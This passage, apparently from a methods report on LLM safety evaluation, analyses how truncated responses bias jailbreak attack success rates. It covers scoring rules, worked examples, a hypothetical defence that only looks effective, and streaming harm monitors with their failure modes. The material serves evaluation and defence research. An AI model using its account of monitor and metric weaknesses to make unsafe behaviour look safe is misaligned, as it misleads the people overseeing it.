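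The rule that a content ASR cannot fall as the cap rises applies when the shorter response is the beginning of the longer one, as it is with greedy decoding in an ordinary model. A diffusion model writes a different text for each length, so its 64-token response is complete in itself, and these results do not contradict the rule. Methods for censored data cannot predict what the model would have written at 512 tokens, so the evaluator has to run it again at that length.

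### How large the effect can be in capability tests

Capability tests provide clearer before-and-after figures because their questions have known answers. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether models do better on published benchmark questions than on reworded versions, a possible sign that the models had seen the questions in training. They gave five open models 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and two reworded versions of each. They first allowed 320 tokens per answer, but many answers were cut off, so they reran the test with 768 tokens.

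| Model | Cut off at 320 tokens | Cut off at 768 tokens | Score at 320 tokens | Score at 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.475 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 0.0% | 0.710 | 0.930 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 0.2% | 0.720 | 0.865 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | 2.0% | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.820 | 0.875 |

The scores are for the published wording, while the cut-off shares also include the reworded versions. The longer cap may not explain the whole gain, because Opoku and Banahene also changed the program that reads the answers. The new program accepted answers in a LaTeX box, which the Qwen models often used instead of the requested phrase. The 22-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B therefore combines the effects of the longer cap and the more lenient program.

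The rerun changed the ranking of the models. SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had the same score at 320 tokens, but Qwen2.5-1.5B was 21 points ahead at 768. Qwen2.5-7B moved from third place to first. But the difference between published and reworded questions, which Opoku and Banahene cared about, barely changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was −0.5 points in the first run and −0.8 in the second. In their first-run comparisons, the cap had cut off similar shares of answers to both kinds of question, so its effects largely cancelled. The same could happen in a safety test that compares two attacks on one model, but only if the cap cuts off similar responses under both.

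The size of the mathematics effect does not carry over to safety scores. A model usually gives the answer to a mathematics problem at the end of its working, so a cut-off response nearly always fails. Harm can begin in the first sentence, and many judges count partial help. Safety scoring is closer to mathematics scoring when a judge requires a complete harmful answer or ignores everything before the final answer. Even then, a mathematics problem has a fixed correct answer, whereas a model that starts to comply with a harmful request may still refuse. The mathematics result shows that truncation can distort scores and change how models rank, but evaluators can measure the distortion in an ASR only by running the same attacks with a higher length limit.

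Length limits affect capability scores less when they are generous. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, raising the limit for Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased its score by 3.2 points. Responses from models outside the Qwen3.8 family rarely reached the limit. Many of the runs that did reach it already contained a complete solution, much as a cut-off response to a harmful request may already contain the harmful content.

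How high a cap must be depends on the model. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) gives the lengths of 45,000 responses from three models, which it calls 70B, Nano and Super. For 70B, 99% of responses ended within 2,039 tokens, compared with 18,096 for Nano and 22,804 for Super. Only 31 responses reached the cap of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of those, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact loop, so a higher cap might only have produced more repetition. These lengths come from capability questions, and a model may write much more or less when it complies with a harmful request.

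## How does each simple scoring rule bias the result?

Evaluators who cannot let every response finish can count the unfinished ones as safe, drop them, count them as harmful, or give the judge the text so far and treat its verdict as final. Each rule depends on an assumption about text that the model never wrote. If the target is the unsafe completion probability, simple algebra gives the size and direction of the bias from each assumption.

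### The error of each rule

Let $r$ be the cut-off share, $a$ the harmful share among finished responses, and $b$ the share of cut-off responses that would have ended harmful. The unsafe completion probability $p$ is then

$$p = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$$

An evaluator can count $r$ and $a$, but $b$ is unknown, so each rule substitutes a different number for it. In the last rule in the table, $f$ is the share of cut-off responses that the judge labels harmful based on the text so far.

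| Rule | Assumed value of $b$ | Reported rate | Error (reported rate minus $p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cut-offs as safe | $0$ | $(1-r)a$ | $-rb$ |
| Drop them | $a$ | $a$ | $r(a-b)$ |
| Count them as harmful | $1$ | $(1-r)a + r$ | $r(1-b)$ |
| Score the fragment as final | $f$ | $(1-r)a + rf$ | $r(f-b)$ |

Counting cut-off responses as safe gives a lower bound on the harmfulness rate, and counting them as harmful gives an upper bound. Dropping them gives the complete-case rate, which always lies between these bounds but can be too high or too low. These are standard results for missing data, although no published jailbreak study appears to have applied them to cut-off responses.

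Survey researchers call the error from dropping cut-off outputs nonresponse bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes how it depends on both the nonresponse rate and the difference between people who answer and people who don't. A high nonresponse rate alone does not prove a large bias. In one comparison in the book, a survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. In Belgium, by contrast, a health survey with a 61.4% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census did. Similarly, if 5% of outputs are cut off, the error from dropping them is at most 5 points. If 40% are cut off, the error could be large but isn't necessarily.

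Counting cut-off outputs as safe is like giving unfinished answers zero in a capability test. The formula predicts that this error goes in one direction only. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this prediction, since raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the result on 197 of 512 questions and made none worse. In a safety test, those improvements would correspond to attacks that succeed after the cap but that the evaluator had recorded as failures.

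Trials of treatments to help people stop smoking often use a rule similar to counting every cut-off response as harmful. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, estimate that about 80% of reports on such trials treat participants with unknown outcomes as smokers. Some evidence supports this assumption. In one hospital trial, researchers telephoned participants who had missed appointments and reported that all of them had resumed smoking. Nobody has shown that nearly all cut-off responses to jailbreaks would turn harmful, so an evaluator has less reason to set $b = 1$.

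An example from Jackson and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. In one arm of an internet-based trial, 351 of 877 participants reported whether they smoked, and 271 of those 351 said they did. Dropping the non-reporters gives a smoking rate of 77%, and counting them as smokers gives 91%. Jackson and colleagues also assumed, for illustration, that non-reporters were somewhat more likely to smoke than similar participants who reported, and obtained 85%. They calculated this as a weighted average of the smoking rates of reporters and non-reporters, which is the formula for $p$ applied to each subgroup.

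Many safety evaluations score the fragment by default, because the judge reads whatever the model wrote before the cap. The medical equivalent is "last observation carried forward", in which a patient's last recorded value replaces the missing final one. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* (Mavridis and White, 2019) calls the assumption behind this method usually unrealistic, but cites a survey of 140 systematic reviews in mental health in which 109 included at least one study that used the method.

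If later text cannot undo harm and the judge makes no mistakes, every harmful fragment belongs to a harmful response, so scoring the fragment can understate the rate but not overstate it ($f \le b$). A judge that labels text harmful too readily can push $f$ above $b$. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), WildGuard's harmful label also covers responses that only begin to comply or repeat the request, some of which might have ended in a refusal.

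### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses to attack prompts, and timeouts cut some of them off. A response is harmful if it contains any hazardous content, so it counts as finished once such content appears. At the end of each interval, timeouts interrupt a random subset of the responses still running.

| Tokens | Running at the start | Turn harmful | End safely | Interrupted at the end |
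|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| After 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | | 220 | 580 | 200 |

Counting the 200 interrupted responses as safe gives 220 out of 1,000, or 22.0%. Dropping them gives 220 out of 800, or 27.5%. Counting them as harmful gives 420 out of 1,000, or 42.0%. A perfect judge would find nothing harmful in the 200 fragments, so scoring the fragments also gives 22.0%.

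The 27.5% figure looks the most trustworthy, because the timeouts had nothing to do with harm. It is still too low. By token 500, 500 responses had reached an outcome, and 100 of them (20%) had turned harmful. The other 500 were longer. Of the 300 longer responses that reached an outcome, 120 (40%) turned harmful. All the timeouts hit longer responses, since a response that has already ended cannot time out. Longer responses therefore make up half of the full set but only 300 of the 800 finished ones:

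$$\tfrac{500}{800}\times 20\% + \tfrac{300}{800}\times 40\% = 27.5\%$$

$$\tfrac{500}{1{,}000}\times 20\% + \tfrac{500}{1{,}000}\times 40\% = 30\%$$

The second line gives the true rate, which survival methods recover from the counts in the table. Because the timeouts were random, the interrupted responses would have turned harmful as often as the other long ones, so $b$ is 40%. With $r = 20\%$ and $a = 27.5\%$, the formulas give errors of −8 percentage points for counting cut-offs as safe, −2.5 for dropping them and +12 for counting them as harmful.

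Dropping the lost responses would not have biased the result if the losses had been unrelated to length. If all 1,000 responses had finished and a disk fault had then deleted 200 at random, the remaining 800 would have had the same mix of short and long responses as the full set, apart from chance differences. Mavridis and White give a similar example of blood pressure readings that are missing because the measuring device broke down. A timeout is different because it is more likely to cut off longer responses.

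A larger sample would make the problem harder to notice because the estimate would become more precise without becoming less biased. With 800 finished responses, the usual 95% confidence interval around 27.5% runs from about 24.4% to 30.6%, which includes the true rate. With 8,000 finished responses in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 26.5% to 28.5%.

Dropping cut-off responses or counting them as safe causes larger errors if a script goes by the stop reason alone, because the rule then also applies to responses that had already turned harmful. Suppose that 50 of the 220 harmful responses in the example were also cut off after the harm began. Dropping all 250 cut-off responses leaves 170 harmful ones out of 750, or 22.7%. Counting them all as safe gives 17.0%. Scoring the fragments keeps the 50 visible cases and gives 22.0%, as before, so it is better than ignoring text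 that the judge could read.

A judge's mistakes can also hide the error. Suppose the judge in the original example labels 80 of the 200 interrupted responses harmful because they open with a promise to help. The reported rate is then 30%, which is correct, but the 80 flagged responses may not be the 80 that would have turned harmful. With another model or cap, the number flagged may differ from the number that would have turned harmful.

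### Why dropping can err in either direction

In the example, dropping cut-offs made the model look safer than it was. Dropping them can also make a model look less safe, because a judge can label a response harmful as soon as the harm begins but cannot confirm that a response is safe until it ends. If a model refuses quickly and takes a long time to reach harmful content, the finished responses contain too many refusals and the complete-case rate is too low. The rate is too high if the model reaches harmful content in its first sentence but gives long answers when it stays harmless, because the cut-offs are then mostly harmless.

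Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how deadly a new disease is while many patients are still ill. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, explain that dividing reported deaths by all reported cases counts patients who will die later as survivors. If cases double every two weeks and deaths enter the records three weeks after cases, the result is too low by a factor of about 2.8. Leaving out patients with unknown outcomes avoids that error, but Lipsitch and colleagues warn that it introduces another if the severity of the illness affects whether the outcome is known.

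Early estimates for COVID-19 show the second problem. By 21 January 2020, four hospital patients in Wuhan had died and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* left out everyone still in hospital and put the risk of death at 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9% to 32%. It warned that this method would overestimate the risk if reports of deaths continued without a matching rise in reported recoveries. A later analysis, *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, treated cases with unknown outcomes as censored instead.

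The closest published study of language models, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026), concerns mathematics. It tested ten model configurations on 2,787 competition problems, with ten attempts at each problem and a cap of 4,096 tokens. It treats right and wrong answers as competing events and responses that reached the cap as censored. On one number theory problem, the same model gave a right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and was still testing prime numbers at the cap in a third.

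Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy among finished responses is measured on a set of responses that changes with the budget. In all ten configurations, the rate at which unfinished responses reached right answers rose early and then fell. In several, unfinished responses eventually reached wrong answers faster than right ones. If that pattern continued past the cap, dropping the capped responses would overstate accuracy, because they would have been less likely to end correctly than those that had finished.

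There is less evidence on timing for harmful text. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that harmful answers came with longer reasoning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that longer responses tended to have higher harmfulness scores, both among refusals and across all scored responses. Both results suggest that capped responses are more harmful than finished ones, so dropping all of them would understate the rate of harmful responses. Neither result shows that length causes harm, but the error from dropping depends only on whether the two are correlated.

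However, these studies measured total length, not the token at which harm began. A long harmful response may turn harmful in its first sentence, in which case an evaluator can score it correctly from the fragment. The type of prompt also affects which responses reach the cap. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* used a cap of 1,024 tokens and supplied the opening words of each response. Fewer than 6% of responses to unsafe prompts reached the cap under any of the openings plotted, while 19% of responses to safe prompts did under one opening. Dropping capped responses from a pooled set of safe and unsafe prompts would therefore change the proportion of each.

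### How the rules change rankings

An error that was the same for every model would leave their order intact. In practice, models differ in how often they reach the cap and in what they would have written after it. If cut-offs count as safe, the measured gap between models 1 and 2 is

$$(p_1 - p_2) - (r_1 b_1 - r_2 b_2)$$

The ranking reverses when the second bracket has the same sign as the true gap and a larger magnitude. When the true rates are equal, any difference in $rb$ produces a false ranking.

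Suppose three models each give 1,000 responses under a 500-token cap, and each would produce 300 harmful responses without the cap. A concise model finishes every response within the cap. A slower model takes longer to reach harmful content, so by token 500 it has produced 150 harmful responses and finished 600 safely. The other 250 are cut off, and 150 of those would have turned harmful. A third model reaches harmful content early but writes long harmless answers, 400 of which are cut off.

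| Model | True rate | Cut-offs safe | Cut-offs dropped | Cut-offs harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Slow to reach harm | 30% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Long harmless answers | 30% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The slower model looks twice as safe as the concise one when cut-offs count as safe, but more dangerous when they count as harmful. Counting cut-offs as safe gives the right rate for the third model, because all its cut-off outputs would have ended safely. Dropping those outputs makes it look the most dangerous of the three. An evaluator who sees only one of these columns cannot tell whether the differences between models come from safety or output length.

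In capability tests, the scoring rule can change how real models rank even at the same token cap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models on three reasoning benchmarks with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with about 71% when truncated answers counted as wrong, followed by LLaMA-3.3 70B with 67.1%. Among problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%, although it ranked no higher than third under the first rule. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute GPT-OSS's overall lead to its higher completion rate rather than to better reasoning.

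Scoring only the problems that every model finished compares the models on the same set, but that set can be small and unusual. On the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. Only 71 of the 198 questions had a finished answer from all four models. GPT-OSS scored 51.0% on the full set and 85.9% on those 71. Part of that increase comes from removing its own truncated answers, and part probably comes from the remaining questions being easier. In a jailbreak test, the equivalent subset would over-represent prompts that every model refuses quickly, so it could make all the models look safer.

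Some of Guedes de Souza and Panisson's other results are less certain. They found 1,193 pairs of runs in which a model gave a right answer under a lower cap and a wrong one under a higher cap, although it finished naturally both times. Variation in the services that hosted the models is a more likely explanation than overthinking, which is their interpretation, because greedy decoding should have reproduced any response that ended before the lower cap. This does not affect the change in which model ranks first on MATH-500, since both rankings come from runs at the same cap.

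Training can also change how often a model reaches the cap. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two training methods, PRDO and GRPO+TS, on small reasoning models. On one benchmark, reasoning reached the cap 41.9% of the time with PRDO and 35.5% with GRPO+TS. On another, the figures were 25.7% and 12.5%. The test appended an answer marker to the truncated reasoning and read off an answer, which resembles scoring the fragment. Because the comparison mixed answer quality with truncation rate, the paper reports it only descriptively.

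Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that dropping cut-off responses would favor most of the stronger models. The weaker configurations tended to write short responses and fail by giving wrong answers, which stay in the data. Most of the stronger ones wrote longer responses and failed more often by running out of tokens, so dropping cut-offs would remove many of their failures and widen their lead. Gemma4-31B, one of the strongest, was an exception because its responses were short and few reached the token cap.

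Counting cut-off outputs as harmful seems cautious for a single model, but in a comparison it would make a defence look better if the undefended model were cut off more often. A similar bias appeared in another smoking trial that Jackson and colleagues reanalysed, where outcomes were missing for 28% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group. Assuming that outcomes were missing at random gave an odds ratio for smoking of 0.72, where a lower ratio favours the treatment. Counting everyone with a missing outcome as a smoker lowered the ratio to 0.62, because more outcomes were missing in the control group.

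The distortion can be greater when the groups receive different rules. Jackson and colleagues obtained odds ratios between 0.40 and 1.05 from the same trial by applying different assumptions to its two arms, and at 1.05 the apparent benefit disappeared. An evaluator can apply different rules to two language models by accident. If one provider returns the partial text when a filter stops a response and another returns nothing, a single script may score the first model's fragments and drop the second model's stopped responses.

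### A defence that only adds a preamble

The same arithmetic can make a useless defence look effective. A hypothetical defence makes a model begin every response with 150 tokens of general remarks about safety, then write what it would have written anyway. The numbers here are invented, because no published study appears to have measured such a defence. The evaluator caps 1,000 responses at 200 tokens each, and 300 of them would turn harmful with or without the defence.

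| | Harmful by token 200 | Ended safely | Cut off | Cut-offs safe | Cut-offs dropped | Cut-offs harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 240 | 700 | 60 | 24.0% | 25.5% | 30.0% |
| Preamble added | 100 | 600 | 300 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 40.0% |

The true attack success rate is 30% in both rows. Counting cut-off outputs as safe makes the preamble appear to reduce attack success by more than half, and dropping them also makes it appear to give a large improvement. Counting them as harmful makes the preamble look worse than no defence.

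If the preamble has $d$ tokens and the cap is $L$, harm appears within the cap only if it would have appeared by token $L - d$ without the preamble:

$$P(T + d \le L) = P(T \le L - d)$$

The defended model at 200 tokens therefore has the same measured attack success rate as the undefended model at 50. At 350 tokens it would reach 24%, the undefended model's rate at 200. Plotted against the cap, its attack success rate follows the undefended model's curve shifted 150 tokens to the right, and levels off at the same height. A defence that prevents harm would lower that height. The fall from 24% to 10% would be a real improvement only if users faced the same 200-token limit.

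Real defences are unlikely to be this neat. A model's opening words influence what it writes next, so a warning at the start might make a later refusal more likely. The nearest measured case is the disclaimer-first defence, which looked far stronger at 64 tokens than at 256. Beyer and colleagues also note that defences can change a model's writing so much that its responses no longer resemble the text a judge was trained on. They recommend checking a sample of verdicts by hand, for instance 100, for each new defence.

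Dropping cut-off responses can instead make a model look more dangerous when its safe responses are long. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, one training method produced much longer refusals than training on a fixed refusal, with the same average harmfulness score after rounding. A short cap would cut off those longer refusals more often. Dropping them would then remove safe responses from the denominator and raise the model's harmfulness score, even though its behaviour was no more harmful.

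## Can harmfulness be judged from an unfinished response?

A judge can label the text that exists, or it can predict whether the full response would have been harmful. In the detective novel example, the model had promised to reveal the ending and begun to describe a storm when it reached the 20-token cap. The correct label for those 20 tokens is "no harm so far". A correct prediction might be that 60% of continuations would name the culprit. Only the prediction helps estimate the unsafe completion probability. An evaluator who scores the fragment as if it were the full response is using the label as a prediction.

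### Labelling the text that exists

Some evaluators now tell their judges how to score cut-off responses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses two rubrics. During training, the judge grades responses from 1 to 5 and must "grade only the harmful content actually present" when a token limit has cut them off. In the final test, the judge labels each response SAFE or UNSAFE, and must choose SAFE if no substantive harmful content has appeared yet.

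Under this instruction, the score estimates harm within the token cap. The instruction works for measuring this because it stops the judge from guessing at the missing text. But the judge then gives the same SAFE label to a finished refusal and to a response that the cap interrupted before any harm began. An evaluator can tell the two apart afterwards only if the stop reason is recorded with the verdict.

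Latif and colleagues show the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, and they note that it can miss harmful content in the middle.

The truncation-aware judge in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* checks whether a response is valid, not whether it is harmful. The paper's attacks briefly retrain a model before it answers, which can make it produce gibberish or empty promises that a harm judge wrongly scores as successful attacks. A response therefore counts as a success only if the validity judge labels it valid and the harm judge labels it unsafe.

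With the first version of its prompt, the validity judge marked some responses as broken only because they were cut off at 150 tokens. On 300 examples with human labels, the harm judge alone was 91.0% accurate and missed 6 harmful responses. Adding the validity judge lowered accuracy to 86.0% and raised the misses to 26. With a revised prompt stating that truncation is not a defect, accuracy returned to 91.0% and misses to 6. The validity judge then also rejected all 50 broken outputs that the researchers added to the test, all of which the harm judge had misclassified.

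With the revised prompt, the score means that the response gave substantive harmful content in its first 150 tokens. The 91.0% accuracy applies only to judging those tokens, not to predicting whether the full response would be harmful.

Clear instructions also help only if the judge can apply them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, on responses from four open models under five attacks. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Moving the decision threshold did not fix this. When ranking responses from Llama-3.1-8B by harmfulness, the judge JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. On several harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

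These responses were hard to judge. Another judge had already flagged all 6,642 as harmful, and the human labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). The set therefore contained few plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the same judges would probably be more accurate on an ordinary set of responses. The audit tested judges' general reliability and did not compare fragments with full responses, but it matters for cut-off outputs because researchers usually train and test predictors on other judges' verdicts.

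### How the Streaming Content Monitor works

*From Judgment to Interference* describes the Streaming Content Monitor, a filter designed for unfinished text. It halts a response once enough tokens look harmful.

The researchers first built a training set, FineHarm, from about 43,600 responses that already had an overall label. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. They kept a response labelled harmful only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a response labelled harmless only if it had none, which left about 29,000 prompt-response pairs. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the function words, such as prepositions, as harmless. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words were labelled harmful.

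The monitor learns from both kinds of label. A token scorer rates each token using only the prompt and the text up to that point. A holistic scorer rates the whole response from the model's internal state at the last token. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{hol}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{logic}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\max}\big)$$

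The first two terms penalise wrong token scores and wrong overall scores. In the third, $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the holistic score and $c_{\max}$ is the highest token score in the response. The penalty is large when the holistic scorer rates the response harmful but no single token has a high score. It therefore pushes the token scorer to find some evidence in every harmful response. Without this term, the macro F1 of the version with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 97.9% to 92.5%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones.)

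After training, the researchers discard the holistic scorer. The token scorer gives each new token $j$ a score $c_j$, and the monitor halts the response at the first token $t$ where at least $k$ scores have reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j \le t} \mathbf{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k$$

A higher $k$ causes fewer false alarms but more misses. As the researchers raised $k$, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

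The three versions of the monitor reached macro F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%, and they halted harmful responses after seeing 18% of the tokens on average. The monitor can call a response harmless only after it ends with fewer than $k$ harmful tokens. If a token cap cuts a response off at 18% of its length and the monitor hasn't flagged it, the missing flag is therefore not a prediction that the rest would have been harmless.

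The early halts also show that much of the harm in FineHarm starts early, which makes it easier to catch. There is some sign that the monitor can anticipate harm. In one example, the model warned that poaching was illegal, then wrote "However" and moved on to instructions, and the monitor responded to that shift.

The data limit what these scores can support. The token labels come from a rule about parts of speech, so an innocent noun in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, and the first flagged token is a poor measure of where harm begins. FineHarm also contains only 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless responses the researchers collected. The sentence rule probably removed many borderline cases, such as a response that quotes something dangerous in order to reject it. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses came from benign prompts.

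### Judges trained on finished responses

Most judges are trained on complete responses, so their training did not include fragments. *From Judgment to Interference* calls this a training-inference gap and measures it by training ordinary classifiers on the full FineHarm responses, then running them on the partial text after every token. The table gives the macro F1.

| Base model | Trained and tested on full responses | Trained on full responses, tested on growing text | Streaming Content Monitor |
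|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4% | 93.2% | not built |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

Most of the loss came from false alarms. The 7B classifier wrongly flagged 37% of harmless responses when it checked them as the text grew, compared with 7% when it read them in full. Repeated checking explains part of this, because a classifier that judges one response hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. An evaluator who judges each cut-off response once, at the cap, would avoid the false alarms that come from repeated checking.

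The 7B classifier also seems to have mainly recognised harmful requests, either from the prompt or from opening words in the response that repeat it. Based on the FineHarm counts, a classifier that ignored the responses and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have a precision of 67.5%, a recall of 98.8% and a macro F1 of 78.3%. The 7B classifier scored 67.9%, 98.4% and 78.6% on growing text. Nearly every prompt in a jailbreak test is harmful, so a judge like this would flag almost every response.

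The most direct test of fragments is in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026). The researchers showed classifiers the same responses in steps of 10%, from the prompt alone to the full text. After 30% of the response, the classifiers had reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful cases above harmless ones across all thresholds. Thresholds chosen for full responses worked less well on fragments. Given only the prompt, one classifier flagged almost every case at its full-response threshold.

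That result is encouraging but does not carry over directly to cut-off outputs, because an evaluator with a 512-token fragment cannot know whether it is 30% of the response or 90%. The score also includes responses that turned harmful within the first 30%, where the classifier only had to recognise harm already present. Prediction matters for responses that still look harmless at the cut-off, and no published test appears to report accuracy for those alone.

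### Predicting the rest of the response

Developers of newer streaming guards, which check text while the model writes it, have tried to deal with the missing context. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that guards without access to future tokens often block sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable under jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that waits for the end of each sentence, because decisions on single tokens are unstable, and that is trained on responses revealed one sentence at a time. However, a guard only has to decide whether to block the text, while an evaluator with missing outcomes needs a probability of harm.

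Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a guard called StreamGuard to estimate something close to that probability. For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens $y_{\le t}$ of a response, and with a judge that answers yes or no, their target is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = P(\text{full response is harmful} \mid x,\, y_{\le t})$$

One method estimates the harmfulness of an unfinished response by sampling ways it could continue. Four language models each write four continuations of the same fragment, a judge scores all 16 completed responses, and the average score becomes the training target. In the novel example, if 10 of the 16 continuations named the culprit, the target for the 20-token fragment would be 0.625, although the fragment itself contains nothing forbidden.

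Kavumba and colleagues contrast this with two other ways to train a guard. Boundary detection, which is the labelling task, teaches the guard to find the point at which the text has already become harmful. The other method gives every fragment the label of the finished response. They object that this marks ordinary openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the finished response is harmful. But a guard trained on enough of these labels should learn how often each opening leads to a harmful response. If 10% of the responses that open with "The" are harmful, it should learn to give "The" a score near 10%. Each final label reflects only one sampled continuation, so it is a noisier target than the average of 16, but it is unbiased if the training responses are typical.

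StreamGuard did better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary detector of the same size. On 813 harmful responses, StreamGuard reacted by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% and missed 4.9% altogether, while Qwen3Guard-Stream reacted by that point in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. However, in 91% of these responses the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the response. The test therefore contains few responses with a long harmless opening before the harm, which are the cases that a token cap makes difficult.

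The prediction also depends on which model writes the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, the guard reacted on time in 93.8% of cases, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. A mixture of models suits a guard that must work with many products. But an evaluator wants to know what the tested model would have written, and that model may refuse more or less often than the four in the mixture.

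*ProbGuard* (2026) comes closest to what an evaluator needs, although its purpose is still to stop harmful responses early. Its guard is trained to predict the probability that continuing from a fragment will produce an unsafe full response, using both the text and the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. The stated aim is for these predictions to be calibrated, so that about 30% of fragments scored 0.3 would go on to become harmful.

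### Filling in the missing outcomes

An evaluator could use such predictions to replace the missing outcomes. Statisticians call this imputation, and it is a standard method, although no published study appears to have applied it to the attack success rate of cut-off responses. Suppose that $H$ of $N$ responses contain visible harm, and let $C$ be the set of responses that stopped early with no harm so far. The evaluator counts each visible case as 1, each safe ending as 0, and each response in $C$ as its predicted probability $\hat q_i$:

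$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\Big(H + \sum_{i \in C} \hat q_i\Big)$$

If $r$ is the share of responses in $C$, $b$ is the share of those that would have turned harmful, and $\bar q$ is the average prediction, the error is

$$\hat p - p = r\,(\bar q - b)$$

This is the same error as for the simple scoring rules, with $\bar q$ in place of 0, 1 or the complete-case rate. It depends only on the average prediction, so a predictor that poorly distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones can still give the right rate.

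In the earlier worked example, 220 of 1,000 responses became visibly harmful, and timeouts cut off 200 others, 80 of which would have become harmful. The true rate is therefore 30%. The table shows the rates that three hypothetical predictors would give.

| Prediction for the 80 that would turn harmful | Prediction for the other 120 | Average prediction | Filled-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 30.0% |
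| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 34.0% |

The predictor in the first row gives the correct rate even though it cannot tell any of the responses apart. The other two get the rate wrong despite ranking every response perfectly. F1 and AUPRC, which most papers on guards report, therefore cannot show whether a guard is suitable for this purpose.

The evaluator should also add up the probabilities rather than use them to label each response safe or harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor in the first row would label all 200 responses safe, and the rate would fall back to 22%.

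Predictions of harmfulness must be calibrated on the responses that were cut off, which are usually the long ones. To compute the expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, researchers group cases with similar predictions, compare the average prediction in each group with the share that turned out harmful, and average the gaps. If this error is 5 percentage points among the cut-off responses and 20% of all responses are cut off, using predictions for those responses makes the overall harmfulness rate wrong by at most 1 percentage point, apart from chance variation.

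A predictor with a low error across all responses can still produce an inaccurate harmfulness rate when its predictions fill in for cut-off responses. Suppose it is exact for nine-tenths of the test cases but 30 percentage points too low for the longest tenth. Its overall calibration error is only 3 points. If the cut-off responses all resemble that longest tenth and make up 20% of the evaluation, the estimated rate is 6 points too low. The evaluator uses predictions only for the cut-off responses, so the predictor's accuracy on other responses does not reduce this error.

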